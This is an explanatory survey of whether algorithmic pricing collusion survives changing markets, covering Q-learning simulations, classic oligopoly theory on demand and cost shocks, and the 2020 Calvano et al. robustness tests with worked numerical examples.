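# Does algorithmic collusion survive changing markets? Evidence from demand shocks, cost shocks and entry

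## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs run by competing firms settle on high prices and keep them there, even though nobody told the programs to and the firms never agreed to it. Economists and computer scientists worry about it partly because such programs are common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, which would be absent in these cases. Much of the evidence that programs can collude this way comes from simulated markets where demand, costs and the set of rivals never change. It is an open question how much of the collusion would survive when these change, as they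 do in real markets.

### Two sellers and two yardsticks

Take two sellers of similar products. Every period both post a price at the same moment, customers pick one product or the other or buy neither, the sellers collect their profits, and it all happens again. The standard simulated version gives each seller a cost of 1 per unit and divides the customers by a logit formula, in which a product's share rises smoothly as its price falls:

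$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $q_i$ is seller $i$'s share of the customers and $p_i$ is its price. The parameter $a$ (set to 2) is the quality of the products, $\mu$ (0.25) is how different the products seem to customers, and $a_0$ (0) is the appeal of buying neither. Each seller's profit per period is $(p_i-1)\,q_i$. Calvano and colleagues used this market in 2020, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the field's standard benchmark.

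The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price if they competed only once. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, puts it at 1.4729. The monopoly price, which maximises the two sellers' joint profit, is 1.9250. Each seller earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and about 0.337 at the monopoly price.

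Both sellers would like to charge 1.925, but either can earn more for a single period by undercutting the other. If one cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, the formula gives the cutter a profit of 0.412 and the other seller 0.200. This temptation would rule out the high price if the sellers competed only once, but in a repeated market the other seller can retaliate. Suppose both charge the competitive price for one period after the cut and then return to 1.925. The cutter's loss depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives next period's profit relative to this period's. With δ at 0.95, a usual value in these simulations, the retaliation costs the cutter about 0.109, which is more than the 0.074 it gained, so undercutting is unprofitable.

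A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever the cause. Collusion, a narrower term, is supracompetitive pricing sustained by strategies that reward high prices and punish undercutting, like the one-period response above. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, describes it as a coordinated strategy that firms stabilise by monitoring one another and punishing those who deviate. But usage is loose, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive outcome, while noting recent warnings against conflating the two.

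The difference matters because programs can also reach high prices by learning badly. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which algorithms chose how much to produce. Output fell below the competitive level, which raises prices, and it fell even further when the algorithms were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Such algorithms cannot punish a rival, so the apparent collusion may have been a failure to find the profitable move.

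Researchers therefore run a deviation test. They take two trained algorithms, force one to undercut the other, and record whether the rival punishes the cut and whether the cut is profitable. Dorner points out that a seller who lowers its price after a rival's cut may simply be acting in its own interest. In the standard market, a seller who expected a rival to stay at 1.66 would earn the most by charging about 1.55. A response is better evidence of punishment if it lowers the punisher's own profit.

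To put results on a common scale, most papers report the profit gain:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, and Δ is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. Note that 1.70 is only halfway between the two benchmark prices. Profit climbs quickly just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price, so a Δ of 0.7 sounds closer to monopoly than the price tag looks. Past the monopoly price Δ comes down again as customers give up on both products. At about 2.35 each, the sellers are back to competitive profits and Δ is 0; beyond that it is negative, a quirk that *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models that set prices, also notes. A low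 Δ does not guarantee low prices.

### How Q-learning picks a price

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table. Each row is a situation, each column is a price the firm could charge, and each cell holds an estimate of the long-run value of charging that price in that situation. Calvano and colleagues use 15 possible prices, running from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. The situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

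After every period the algorithm revises one cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi_t+\delta\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\right]$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the old estimate for situation $s$ and price $a$ (not the quality number above). $\pi_t$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the situation that results, and the term with "max" is the highest entry in the row for $s'$, which is the algorithm's current estimate of the best value it can get by continuing from there. δ is again the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. If the old entry is 5.0, the profit is 0.30, the best entry in the next row is 6.0, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.7) = 5.15. The other 3,374 cells don't change.

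An algorithm that always charged the price with the highest entry would never gather data on the others, so the designers make it experiment. With probability $\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$ it charges a random price; otherwise it charges the price with the highest entry in the row. In the main 2020 experiment, β was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance of a random price was 67 percent after 100,000 periods, 13.5 percent after 500,000 and about 2 percent after a million.

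The size of the table only partly explains why learning is slow. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that 67,500 periods of purely random pricing would be enough to visit every cell 20 times on average. But an algorithm can't learn to collude with a rival that is pricing at random, because such a rival doesn't punish anything. Experimentation has to decrease first, which raises the total towards a million periods.

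Without last period's prices, the table would have a single row, and the algorithm couldn't treat a rival who undercut differently from one who didn't. Including them lets the algorithm hold a high price in the row where both firms charged 1.78 and a low price in the row where the rival dropped to 1.51. The table is then a full list of reactions, and a punishment is a row with a low price in it. Keeping only one period of history is a compromise, because each extra period multiplies the number of rows by 225.

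Researchers like Q-learning because it has few components, each with an economic meaning. However, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that it is especially widespread in real pricing.

### The kinds of change

Frick lists features missing from the usual market: random demand, changing costs, capacity limits, entry and exit, and differences in what the firms know. "Changing market" can mean adding any of these, and the experiments that do so vary more than their titles suggest.

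A shock is a change in demand or cost that comes from outside the firms. The simplest kind is independent, meaning that it takes a new value each period and today's value doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Sometimes firms see the shock before they set prices. Ye (2025) studies this case in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, where a common third party supplies the demand information. The algorithm's situation then includes current demand as well as past prices, so two possible demand levels would double the number of rows from 225 to 450. A firm that sees a boom before setting its price can also choose to undercut its rivals during the boom.

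In other experiments, the firms set prices without knowing current demand. Calvano and colleagues let $a_0$, the appeal of buying neither product, take one of three values at random each period, and their algorithms chose prices without knowing which. If $a_0$ rises from 0 to 0.25 while both sellers charge 1.70, each seller's profit falls from 0.304 to 0.248. A rival's price cut from 1.70 to about 1.60 would reduce a seller's profit by the same amount. The algorithms in that experiment could tell the two causes apart because they could see the rival's last price. Under imperfect monitoring, a firm also cannot see its rivals' actions and has to infer them from noisy market results. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies a market of this sort.

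Persistent shocks last and fade over several periods. Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, generate them with the rule

$$z_{i,t}=\rho\,z_{i,t-1}+\eta_{i,t}$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the shock to firm $i$'s demand, $\eta_{i,t}$ is a fresh random disturbance and ρ is the share of the old shock that carries over. With ρ at 0.3, only 9 percent of a disturbance is left after two periods. With ρ at 0.95, about half of it is still there after 13 or 14. Past conditions now help to predict future ones, but only for a firm that can observe them or work them out, and in this experiment the shocks are hidden.

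The subscript $i$ in that rule distinguishes firm-specific shocks from market-wide ones. A market-wide shock hits both sellers together, as a cold summer hits everyone who sells ice cream, while a firm-specific shock hits only one. Sravon and colleagues give each firm its own draws. Firm-specific shocks complicate collusion even when every price is public, because a firm that sees its rival's price drop may not be able to tell whether the rival is cheating or its costs fell. Calvano and colleagues raised this problem and left persistent firm-specific shocks out of their 2020 experiments.

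Entry and exit change the competitive and monopoly prices as well as the number of sellers. For the standard market, *Who Leads and Who Collects* reports a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05 with four sellers, compared with 1.47 and 1.93 with two. If two firms enter a two-seller market, a price of 1.47 goes from competitive to supracompetitive even if no seller changes its price.

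Finally, there are lasting shifts, after which the old conditions do not return. For example, a product goes out of fashion, or a permanent tax raises costs.

### Random is not the same as new

Most of the changes above occur within a stationary market, meaning one that may fluctuate but whose fluctuations follow fixed probabilities. For example, demand is stationary if it always takes one of three levels with equal probability. Demand that follows the persistent rule above is also stationary, as long as ρ is below 1 and stays the same. A market can be stationary even if a rival comes and goes. In one of the 2020 experiments, a firm entered or left with a fixed probability of 0.1 percent per period.

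An algorithm in such a market trains on the same fluctuations it later faces. Over a million periods with three equally likely demand levels, it meets each level more than 300,000 times, so the prices it settles on reflect experience with all three. An experiment like this can show whether algorithms can learn to collude when demand fluctuates, but not what happens when algorithms trained in one market are placed in another.

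That second case needs a nonstationary market, one where the probabilities themselves change. After a lasting fall in demand, the table still describes the old conditions and is hard to correct because exploration fades. On the 2020 schedule, an algorithm that has run for two million periods tries a random price about once every 3,000 periods. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, make this criticism of the literature, adding that real demand is unlikely to stay stable for long and that firms may need programs that never stop experimenting. They kept exploration constant in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-choice game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They measured the share of time the algorithms spent on cooperative strategies, rather than where they ended up, and found that these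 strategies can still dominate. The game's payoffs stayed fixed, so the result covers disturbance from the learners but not from the market.

The learning algorithms are themselves a source of change. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy, under certain conditions, when a single decision-maker faces a stationary problem. That guarantee no longer holds when two firms are learning, because the profit from charging 1.70 depends on what the other firm does, and the other firm keeps revising its table. Even a simulated market with no outside shocks is therefore nonstationary from each firm's side while both are learning. It settles only when the algorithms have nearly stopped experimenting, and Calvano and colleagues could check only afterwards whether they had reached stable behaviour.

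Dorner is sceptical that collusion in simple simulated markets carries over to real ones, because the simulations leave out many of the problems that machine learning meets in practice, and those problems could make collusion especially hard to learn. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, acknowledge that fluctuating demand and supply may make collusion less likely, but they see its appearance in the simple model as a strong sign that it may also occur in more complex settings.

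## 1964 to 1991: what economic theory says shocks do to collusion

Economists asked whether collusion survives fluctuating demand long before anyone simulated a pricing algorithm. Their models describe firms that understand the market and calculate correctly, while a Q-learning program starts with no information about the market. Once it has learned to price well, however, it faces the same trade-off as those firms, so the models help show which high prices would be profitable for it to keep.

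Collusion lasts only if undercutting doesn't pay. Let $\pi^C$ be a firm's profit per period while it colludes, $\pi^D$ its profit in the one period when it undercuts, and $\pi^P$ its profit while its rivals punish it. If the rivals respond to a cut by charging the competitive price for good, the firm does better to keep the high price when

$$\pi^D-\pi^C\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\pi^C-\pi^P)$$

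The left side is the one-off gain. The right side is the discounted sum of the losses in all later periods, using the fact that δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1−δ). That factor is 19 when δ is 0.95 and 1 when δ is 0.5. In the standard logit market the gain is 0.074 and the loss is 0.114 per period, so permanent punishment would deter a price cut for any δ above about 0.4.

Most classic models use identical products, which makes cheating more tempting because the smallest price cut wins every customer. Two colluding firms each earn half the monopoly profit. A firm that undercuts earns almost all of it for one period, and then competition drives profits to zero. The one-period gain and the later loss per period are both half the monopoly profit, so collusion is sustainable only if δ/(1−δ) is at least 1, where δ is the discount factor. This means δ must be at least 0.5. With three firms the minimum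 rises to 0.667, because a firm that undercuts gains two thirds of the monopoly profit and loses only one third in each later period.

### Secret price cuts

The condition assumes that rivals notice a price cut. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that collusion often fails because they don't, and treated policing a cartel as a problem of information. He had in mind sellers who negotiate with buyers one at a time and can give discounts secretly. Suppose rivals have a 1 percent chance of learning about each discount. A seller who gives it to 100 buyers then has a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one who gives it to 1,000 is almost sure to be. Stigler concluded that sellers can collude more easily against many small buyers than against a few large ones. Public contracts with sealed bids are the easiest to police, because officials open the bids in public.

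When prices are private, a seller has to infer cheating from lost customers, who may have left for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing with a die that may be loaded. If a player expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20, the evidence of a loaded die is weak, because a fair die would produce that result about 8 percent of the time. A fair die would produce 40 losses in 100 rounds about 2 percent of the time, and 400 in 1,000 almost never. A seller likewise needs many observations to detect cheating, and the cheater profits in the meantime.

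Turnover among buyers makes the inference even harder. In one of Stigler's calculations, ten sellers share 100 established buyers, and rivals pool their records to look for a seller who is winning too many new buyers. A secret price-cutter can raise its sales by about 6 percent before the others suspect it if new buyers arrive at a rate of 1 percent per round, and by 24 percent if the rate is 25 percent. Stigler expected firms that have trouble detecting price cuts to settle for prices not much above the competitive level, which keeps the temptation to cheat small.

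Posted online prices remove much of this difficulty, since a rival's program can read them. Personal discounts would bring it back.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, turned Stigler's problem into a model. Each firm privately decides how much to produce. All firms then see a single market price, which depends on total output and on a random demand shock that nobody observes. A low price may therefore mean that demand was weak or that a firm overproduced.

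The firms handle this with a trigger price. While the market price stays above the trigger, they hold output down. When it falls below, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then start colluding again. If F is the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period, and the price war lasts T − 1 periods, the value of the arrangement to a firm is

$$V=\frac{\pi^P}{1-\delta}+\frac{\pi^C-\pi^P}{1-\delta+(\delta-\delta^T)F}$$

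The first term is what the firm would earn if everyone competed forever, and the second is what collusion adds. A firm that overproduces earns more now but pushes the market price down a little, which raises F. These two effects balance at the collusive output, so the firm has no reason to produce more.

It follows that nobody cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can work out that weak demand was to blame, because they know that none of them had a reason to overproduce. They still go through with the price war because, if they let a low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would start doing it. A series of price wars can therefore be part of successful collusion, although observers had usually taken it as a sign that a cartel was falling apart.

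In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, F is 2.5 percent and a price war lasts ten weeks, so the firms have roughly one war a year and spend a fifth of their time competing. The profit gain Δ could then be at most 0.8. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) later found in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that firms in such a market need only two output levels to do as well as possible, so some of the best schemes switch abruptly between collusion and punishment.

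The same thing can happen when firms set prices. Suppose two firms sell identical products, each sees only its own sales, and no customers turn up in 10 percent of periods. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether the market was empty or its rival undercut it. If it responds by competing forever, collusion has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, and the condition becomes 0.9 × δ ≥ 0.5. The minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.556. If the market were empty at least half the time, no δ below 1 would be enough. More patient firms can deter cheating with shorter punishments. At a δ of 0.95, two periods of competition after every period without sales would be enough, and the firms would compete a sixth of the time.

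Hidden demand causes this trouble only under imperfect monitoring, a case that Calvano and colleagues later tested with Q-learning.

### Why booms are tempting

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), the working paper behind a much-cited 1986 article, models independent demand shocks that every firm sees before setting its price. A firm that undercuts its rivals in a boom captures an unusually large market, but it is punished in later periods, when demand will on average be ordinary, so the gain from cheating rises with current demand while the loss stays the same.

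In one example, two firms with zero costs sell identical products. Demand is equally likely to be 6 − p (a slump) or 10 − p (a boom), where p is the lower of the two prices.

In a slump the monopoly price is 3, because 3 × (6 − 3) = 9 is the highest joint profit available. In a boom it is 5, with a joint profit of 25. The colluding firms split these, so each earns 4.5 in a slump and 12.5 in a boom, or 8.5 on average. An undercutter takes the whole market and doubles its profit for one period, which makes the gain from cheating 4.5 in a slump and 12.5 in a boom. The loss is 8.5 per period from then on, whichever state the firm cheated in. To deter cheating in a boom, the firms need

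$$12.5\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 8.5$$

which gives a δ of at least 12.5/21, or about 0.595. Without shocks, 0.5 would have been enough.

Below 0.595 the firms don't have to abandon collusion. They can lower the boom price until cheating stops being worthwhile. Let x be each firm's boom profit at the reduced price. An undercutter would still double it, so the gain from cheating is x, and the average profit at stake is (4.5 + x)/2. The highest boom profit the firms can sustain solves

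$$x=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{4.5+x}{2}$$

The boom price falls to the slump price of 3 when joint boom profit is 3 × 7 = 21, which makes x 10.5. The equation then gives δ/(1−δ) = 10.5/7.5 = 1.4, so δ is about 0.583. For any lower δ, the firms charge less in a boom than in a slump, which is countercyclical pricing.

At a δ of 0.55, δ/(1−δ) is 1.222 and the equation gives an x of about 7.07. The joint boom profit is then 14.14, and solving p(10 − p) = 14.14 gives a boom price of about 1.70. The slump price stays at 3, because a firm that cheats in a slump gains only 4.5 and loses profits worth 7.07. Each firm earns 5.79 per period on average, a Δ of 0.68. If δ falls to 0.5, the boom price falls to 1. Below that δ, the firms cannot sustain collusion in either state.

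The shocks therefore matter only in a fairly narrow range, when the discount factor δ is between 0.5 and 0.595. A δ this low can represent punishments that don't last as well as impatient firms. Rotemberg and Saloner chose low values in their own examples partly to make up for assuming endless punishments, which they found unconvincing for industries where the members change.

The boom effect also depends on the firms' costs and on whether they choose prices or output. If costs rise steeply with output, then once demand is high enough, an undercutter won't want to serve the whole market, and further increases in demand make cheating less attractive. In Rotemberg and Saloner's numerical example, the collusive price first rises with demand, then falls, and finally rises again. Their results are also weaker for firms that choose output, because some increases in demand then reduce the temptation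 to cheat.

Both pairs of economists found support in the same cartel, a group of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the east coast in the 1880s. Green and Porter thought its recurring price wars fitted their model and cited Porter's statistical work on it. Rotemberg and Saloner noted that the worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the heaviest rail shipments. Low prices could have caused the heavy shipments, so they also checked how long ice had closed the competing route across the Great Lakes. The closures were longest in 1881 and 1885. In 1883 the ice lasted as long as in 1884 but there was no price war, which they attributed to a harvest 12 percent smaller. Seven yearly observations, one of which needs a special explanation, can't settle the matter. But Rotemberg and Saloner found no evidence in Porter's own estimates that the wars followed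 unexpectedly weak demand.

### When today's demand predicts tomorrow's

Real booms tend to last. Rotemberg and Saloner noted that if firms expected demand to stay high, the threat of losing high future profits might be enough to keep them colluding during the boom.

In the example, a boom profit of 12.5 is 4 above the average. If demand has a correlation of ρ from one period to the next, a firm in a boom can expect profits to be 4ρ above average next period, 4ρ² above it the period after, and so on. The condition for full collusion in a boom becomes

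$$12.5\;\le\;8.5\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}+4\,\frac{\rho\delta}{1-\rho\delta}$$

If each state has a 90 percent chance of repeating, ρ is 0.8 and the minimum δ drops from 0.595 to about 0.53. If each state has a 90 percent chance of giving way to the other, ρ is −0.8 and the minimum rises to about 0.62, so collusion is hardest to sustain in a boom that everyone knows will be brief.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, studied demand that moves in a cycle, so that firms can see a recession coming. They found that although the gain from cheating is greatest in a boom, collusion is hardest during recessions, because a cheater then has relatively little profit to lose in a price war. At the same level of demand, the collusive price is lower when demand is falling than when it is rising, so a firm that knows only current demand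 can't tell which price to charge.

But Kandori (1991) showed in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms* that countercyclical pricing survives correlated shocks if the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain relation. *Collusion over the Business Cycle* (1997) looks at the growth of demand rather than its level. In its model, the best collusive prices may rise in fast-growth phases if such phases tend to persist, and fall in them if fast and slow growth tend to alternate.

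### Costs that only one firm can see

With linear demand, a visible fall in everyone's costs has the same effect as a rise in demand. If demand is 10 − p in every period and the unit cost is 4 or 0 with equal probability, the profits are again 9 and 25. At a δ of 0.55, the firms charge 7 when the cost is 4 and 1.70 when it is 0, so their margin falls from 3 to 1.70 when costs fall.

Firm-specific costs that rivals can't see raise a different problem. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) models firms that each have a new private cost every period and set prices that everyone can see. Suppose two firms have unit costs that are independently 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a single customer will pay up to 6. If both firms always charge 6 and share the sales, their average cost is 1 and their joint profit is 5. If the firm with the lower cost always made the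 sale, the average cost would be 0.5 and the joint profit 5.5.

To collect the extra 0.5, a firm would have to charge a little less whenever its cost was low. But a firm with a cost of 2 could charge the low price too, and nobody could prove it was lying. To discourage this, the firms would have to set the low price very low or follow it with a price war. Athey and colleagues found that doing so cancels the benefit. If prices always reflect costs in full, symmetric collusion earns no more than ordinary competition. For a wide range of cost distributions, patient firms do best to charge one rigid price whatever their costs, without any price wars.

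With a rigid price, firms also don't have to work out whether a rival cut its price to cheat or because its costs fell, since any cut counts as cheating. Athey and colleagues mention a European cartonboard cartel that kept market shares stable and revised its fixed price only every six months. When prices are rigid, customers don't benefit from temporary cost savings, and some of the output comes from firms with higher costs than their rivals.

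Less patient firms can't hold a fully rigid price, because undercutting is too profitable for a firm with an unusually low cost. The best scheme may then include an escape clause that lets such a firm charge less without retaliation. If firms also face demand shocks they can observe, these cuts may occur only when demand is high, in line with Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning.

The rigid-price result applies to schemes that treat all firms alike. Firms that talk to one another can do better by giving a firm that reports high costs a larger market share later. That requires records and messages, so it suits an organised cartel better than pricing programs that never communicate. *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) extended the analysis to private costs that carry over from one period to the next. According to a 2004 version, sufficiently patient firms still do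 best with a rigid price if their costs never change, again for a broad class of cost distributions. If costs change gradually, the best scheme shifts some sales to the lower-cost firm.

### Better forecasts can hurt a cartel

Pricing software also predicts demand, so it can reveal a shock before firms set their prices. Suppose the two firms in the boom-and-slump example set prices before they know demand, but can see each other's past prices. Average demand is 8 − p, so they charge 4 in every period and expect to earn 8 each. A firm that cheats gains 8 once and then loses 8 in every later period, so collusion requires a δ of at least 0.5. A perfect forecast raises that minimum to 0.595, which makes collusion harder to sustain.

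At a δ of 0.55, the forecast replaces a steady price of 4 with prices of 3 in slumps and 1.70 in booms. Each firm's average profit falls from 8 to 5.79, and customers are better off. At a δ of 0.9, the firms can use the forecast to charge 3 in slumps and 5 in booms, which raises their average profit to 8.5 each and leaves customers worse off. The effects on profits and customers both reverse at a δ of about 0.59.

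In *Collusion by Algorithm* (2019), Miklós-Thal and Tucker build a full model of this trade-off. Better forecasts help firms fit their prices to demand but increase the temptation to undercut when a forecast is high, which can lower prices. In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), they use this finding to argue that fears about pricing algorithms may be overblown. The argument is sound for firms that can only just sustain collusion, but it seems weaker for firms that reprice every day or every hour. Their next period is so close that δ is nearly 1, and a boom lasts for many periods, which also makes collusion easier to sustain. Both differences make it more likely that forecasts help the firms.

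The accuracy of firms' forecasts also matters. *Collusion, Fluctuating Demand, and Price Rigidity* (Hanazono and Yang, 2007) models firms that each receive a private signal of demand. It finds that rigid prices are best when the signals are poor, because a firm that lowered its price on a bad signal would look much like one that was cheating. O'Connor and Wilson (2021), whose model Ye groups with Miklós-Thal and Tucker's, found that better information can help or hinder collusion, depending on the market. Better information reduces the uncertainty that hinders coordination, but it also helps a firm choose when to cheat.

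Martin and Rasch (2022; journal version 2024) studied forecasting when firms can't see one another's actions. As predictions improve, profits first fall, because cheating becomes more tempting, and later rise. With perfect predictions, a firm that loses sales can tell whether weak demand is the cause, so the market works as if every action were visible. A large improvement in forecasting could therefore raise profits even if a modest one would lower them.

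### Predictions for each kind of change

The table applies the incentive condition to two firms that sell identical products and punish deviations permanently. The middle column shows the lowest δ at which they can sustain the monopoly price, so a higher number means collusion is harder.

| Change in the market | Lowest δ | What theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | A constant monopoly price |
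| Visible, independent demand shocks | 0.595 | Below this δ, reduced prices in booms |
| Visible demand that usually repeats | 0.53 | A weaker boom effect |
| Visible demand that usually reverses | 0.62 | A stronger boom effect |
| Hidden demand, visible prices | 0.50 | One price for all states and no price wars |
| Hidden demand and hidden prices, no customers in 10 percent of periods | 0.556 | Price wars although nobody cheats |
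| Visible market-wide cost shocks (cost of 0 or 4) | 0.595 | Below this δ, reduced margins when costs are low |
| Private firm-specific cost shocks | depends on the costs | A rigid price if firms are patient |
| A third firm enters for good | 0.667 | Harder collusion in every state |
| Profits shrink by 10 percent every period | 0.556 | Harder collusion as the future loses value |

A single lasting fall in demand isn't in the table because it shrinks the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion, leaving the minimum at 0.5. But it also changes the monopoly price, and the first firm to lower its price may appear to be cheating. The models avoid this problem by assuming that every firm already knows what the others will do. Green and Porter acknowledged that they needed a stable industry for that assumption to be believable.

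Simulations usually set δ at 0.95, well above every number in the table. When demand is visible and takes two equally likely levels, even the most extreme swings can't raise the minimum δ above 0.667. So if Q-learning programs with a δ of 0.95 charge less once demand starts to fluctuate visibly, and their punishments last long enough, the temptation to undercut during booms is unlikely to be the reason, and difficulty in learning is a more likely one.

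## 2020: the first simulations and their own tests with changing conditions

Calvano and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether simple programs could learn to collude. Most of their 2020 paper is about a market that never changes, and they test random demand and changing rivals later, as checks on the main result. Those checks are a useful place to start because each one changes a single feature of the market and can be compared with the unchanging baseline.

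### The unchanging market

The main experiment ran the standard two-seller market 1,000 times. The algorithms chose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The competitive price lies between the second- and third-lowest of these prices, and the monopoly price between the second- and third-highest. If both sellers always charged the third-lowest price, 1.51, the profit gain Δ would be about 0.12, so a small positive Δ in these experiments can mean the sellers are competing.

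A run ended when neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row, or after a billion periods if that never happened. Nearly all runs settled before that limit. Settling took more than 1.5 million periods on average in the main experiment, and between 400,000 and several million with other rates of learning and exploration.

If each price lasted an hour, 1.5 million periods would be about 170 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that this was slow, but noted that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle and that faster algorithms exist. Frick later tested one of these, soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to adjust its estimates for many prices at once. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly pricing. However, it punished a one-period price cut enough to make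 the cut unprofitable in only 36 percent of the tests, and Frick also kept market conditions constant.

In the main Q-learning experiment, Δ averaged 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers tried 10,000 other combinations of learning rate and exploration. In 28 percent of runs, both sellers settled on the same constant price, most often 1.78. In another 37 percent, they settled on constant but different prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

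The researchers also tested two cases where collusion shouldn't work. Δ was about 0.19 for algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, and 0.16 for algorithms with a discount factor of 0.35, for which future punishment matters little. Both values are close to the competitive level on this price grid.

### What happens after a price cut

For the deviation test, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most if the rival didn't react. In the next period the rival cut its own price by about 13 percent, from 1.78 to about 1.54, which is still above the competitive price. The size of the original cut made little difference. The algorithm that had undercut also kept its price low in that period, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. Undercutting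 was unprofitable in 94 percent of runs and typically cost the undercutter 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

After a small price cut, both prices fell further before they recovered. The researchers thought this would be expected if the algorithms were punishing the cut, but hard to explain if prices were simply returning to a stable level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that interpretation. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market and saw the same reaction, and the one-period price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But when they forced an algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival reacted in much the same way, typically cutting its price from 1.78 to about 1.51 before returning to its earlier price. In 89 percent of pairs, prices eventually returned to the same place from all 225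 situations. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92 percent of their runs and took it as a sign that the algorithms reliably restart cooperation after any disturbance.

To look for better ways to cheat, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also froze one algorithm's table and calculated the most profitable plan against it, allowing for repeated undercutting. On average, the best plan earned 17.5 percent more than continuing as before. At least one seller could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, which reported that each algorithm was playing a best response to the other in about half of runs, and that the average shortfall from a best response was 0.2 percent.

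Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the 2020 figure covers only single-step departures from the learned strategy. But the appendix to the 2020 paper defines the shortfall relative to a full best response, so that difference may not explain the gap. The training also differed, as the 2026 experiment restarted prices at random every 10,000 periods and stopped after two million. In five pairs trained with a method closer to the original, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent, but five pairs is a small sample.

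Both teams accept that prices are high and that a simple one-period price cut usually fails. Their dispute matters for changing markets because the classic models assume that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. If prices stay high only because the algorithms have stopped trying profitable forms of cheating, those models are a poor guide to which shocks would lower prices.

### Random demand

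Calvano and colleagues kept the learning settings fixed while they changed the market. In the table of their results, "Equilibrium" is the share of runs in which each algorithm played a best response to the other, and the last two columns come from the deviation test.

| Market | Δ | Equilibrium | Rival's price cut in response | Undercutting unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, no change | 0.85 | 51% | 13% | 94% |
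| Demand shocks of 0.15 | 0.80 | 43% | 13% | 88% |
| Demand shocks of 0.25 | 0.70 | 34% | 13% | 84% |
| Three sellers, no change | 0.64 | 18% | 8% | 88% |
| Third seller comes and goes, 0.1% chance per period | 0.58 | 5% | 0.6% | 43% |
| Third seller comes and goes, 0.01% chance per period | 0.57 | 7% | 0.9% | 45% |

In the demand test, the hidden shocks to $a_0$, the appeal of buying neither product, were equally likely to be zero, positive or negative, with positive and negative shocks of the same size. With shocks of 0.25 and both sellers charging 1.70, each seller's profit varies between 0.248 and 0.332. Shocks of 0.05 had no visible effect on Δ. Shocks of 0.25 lowered Δ by 15 points, but it remained far above the competitive level.

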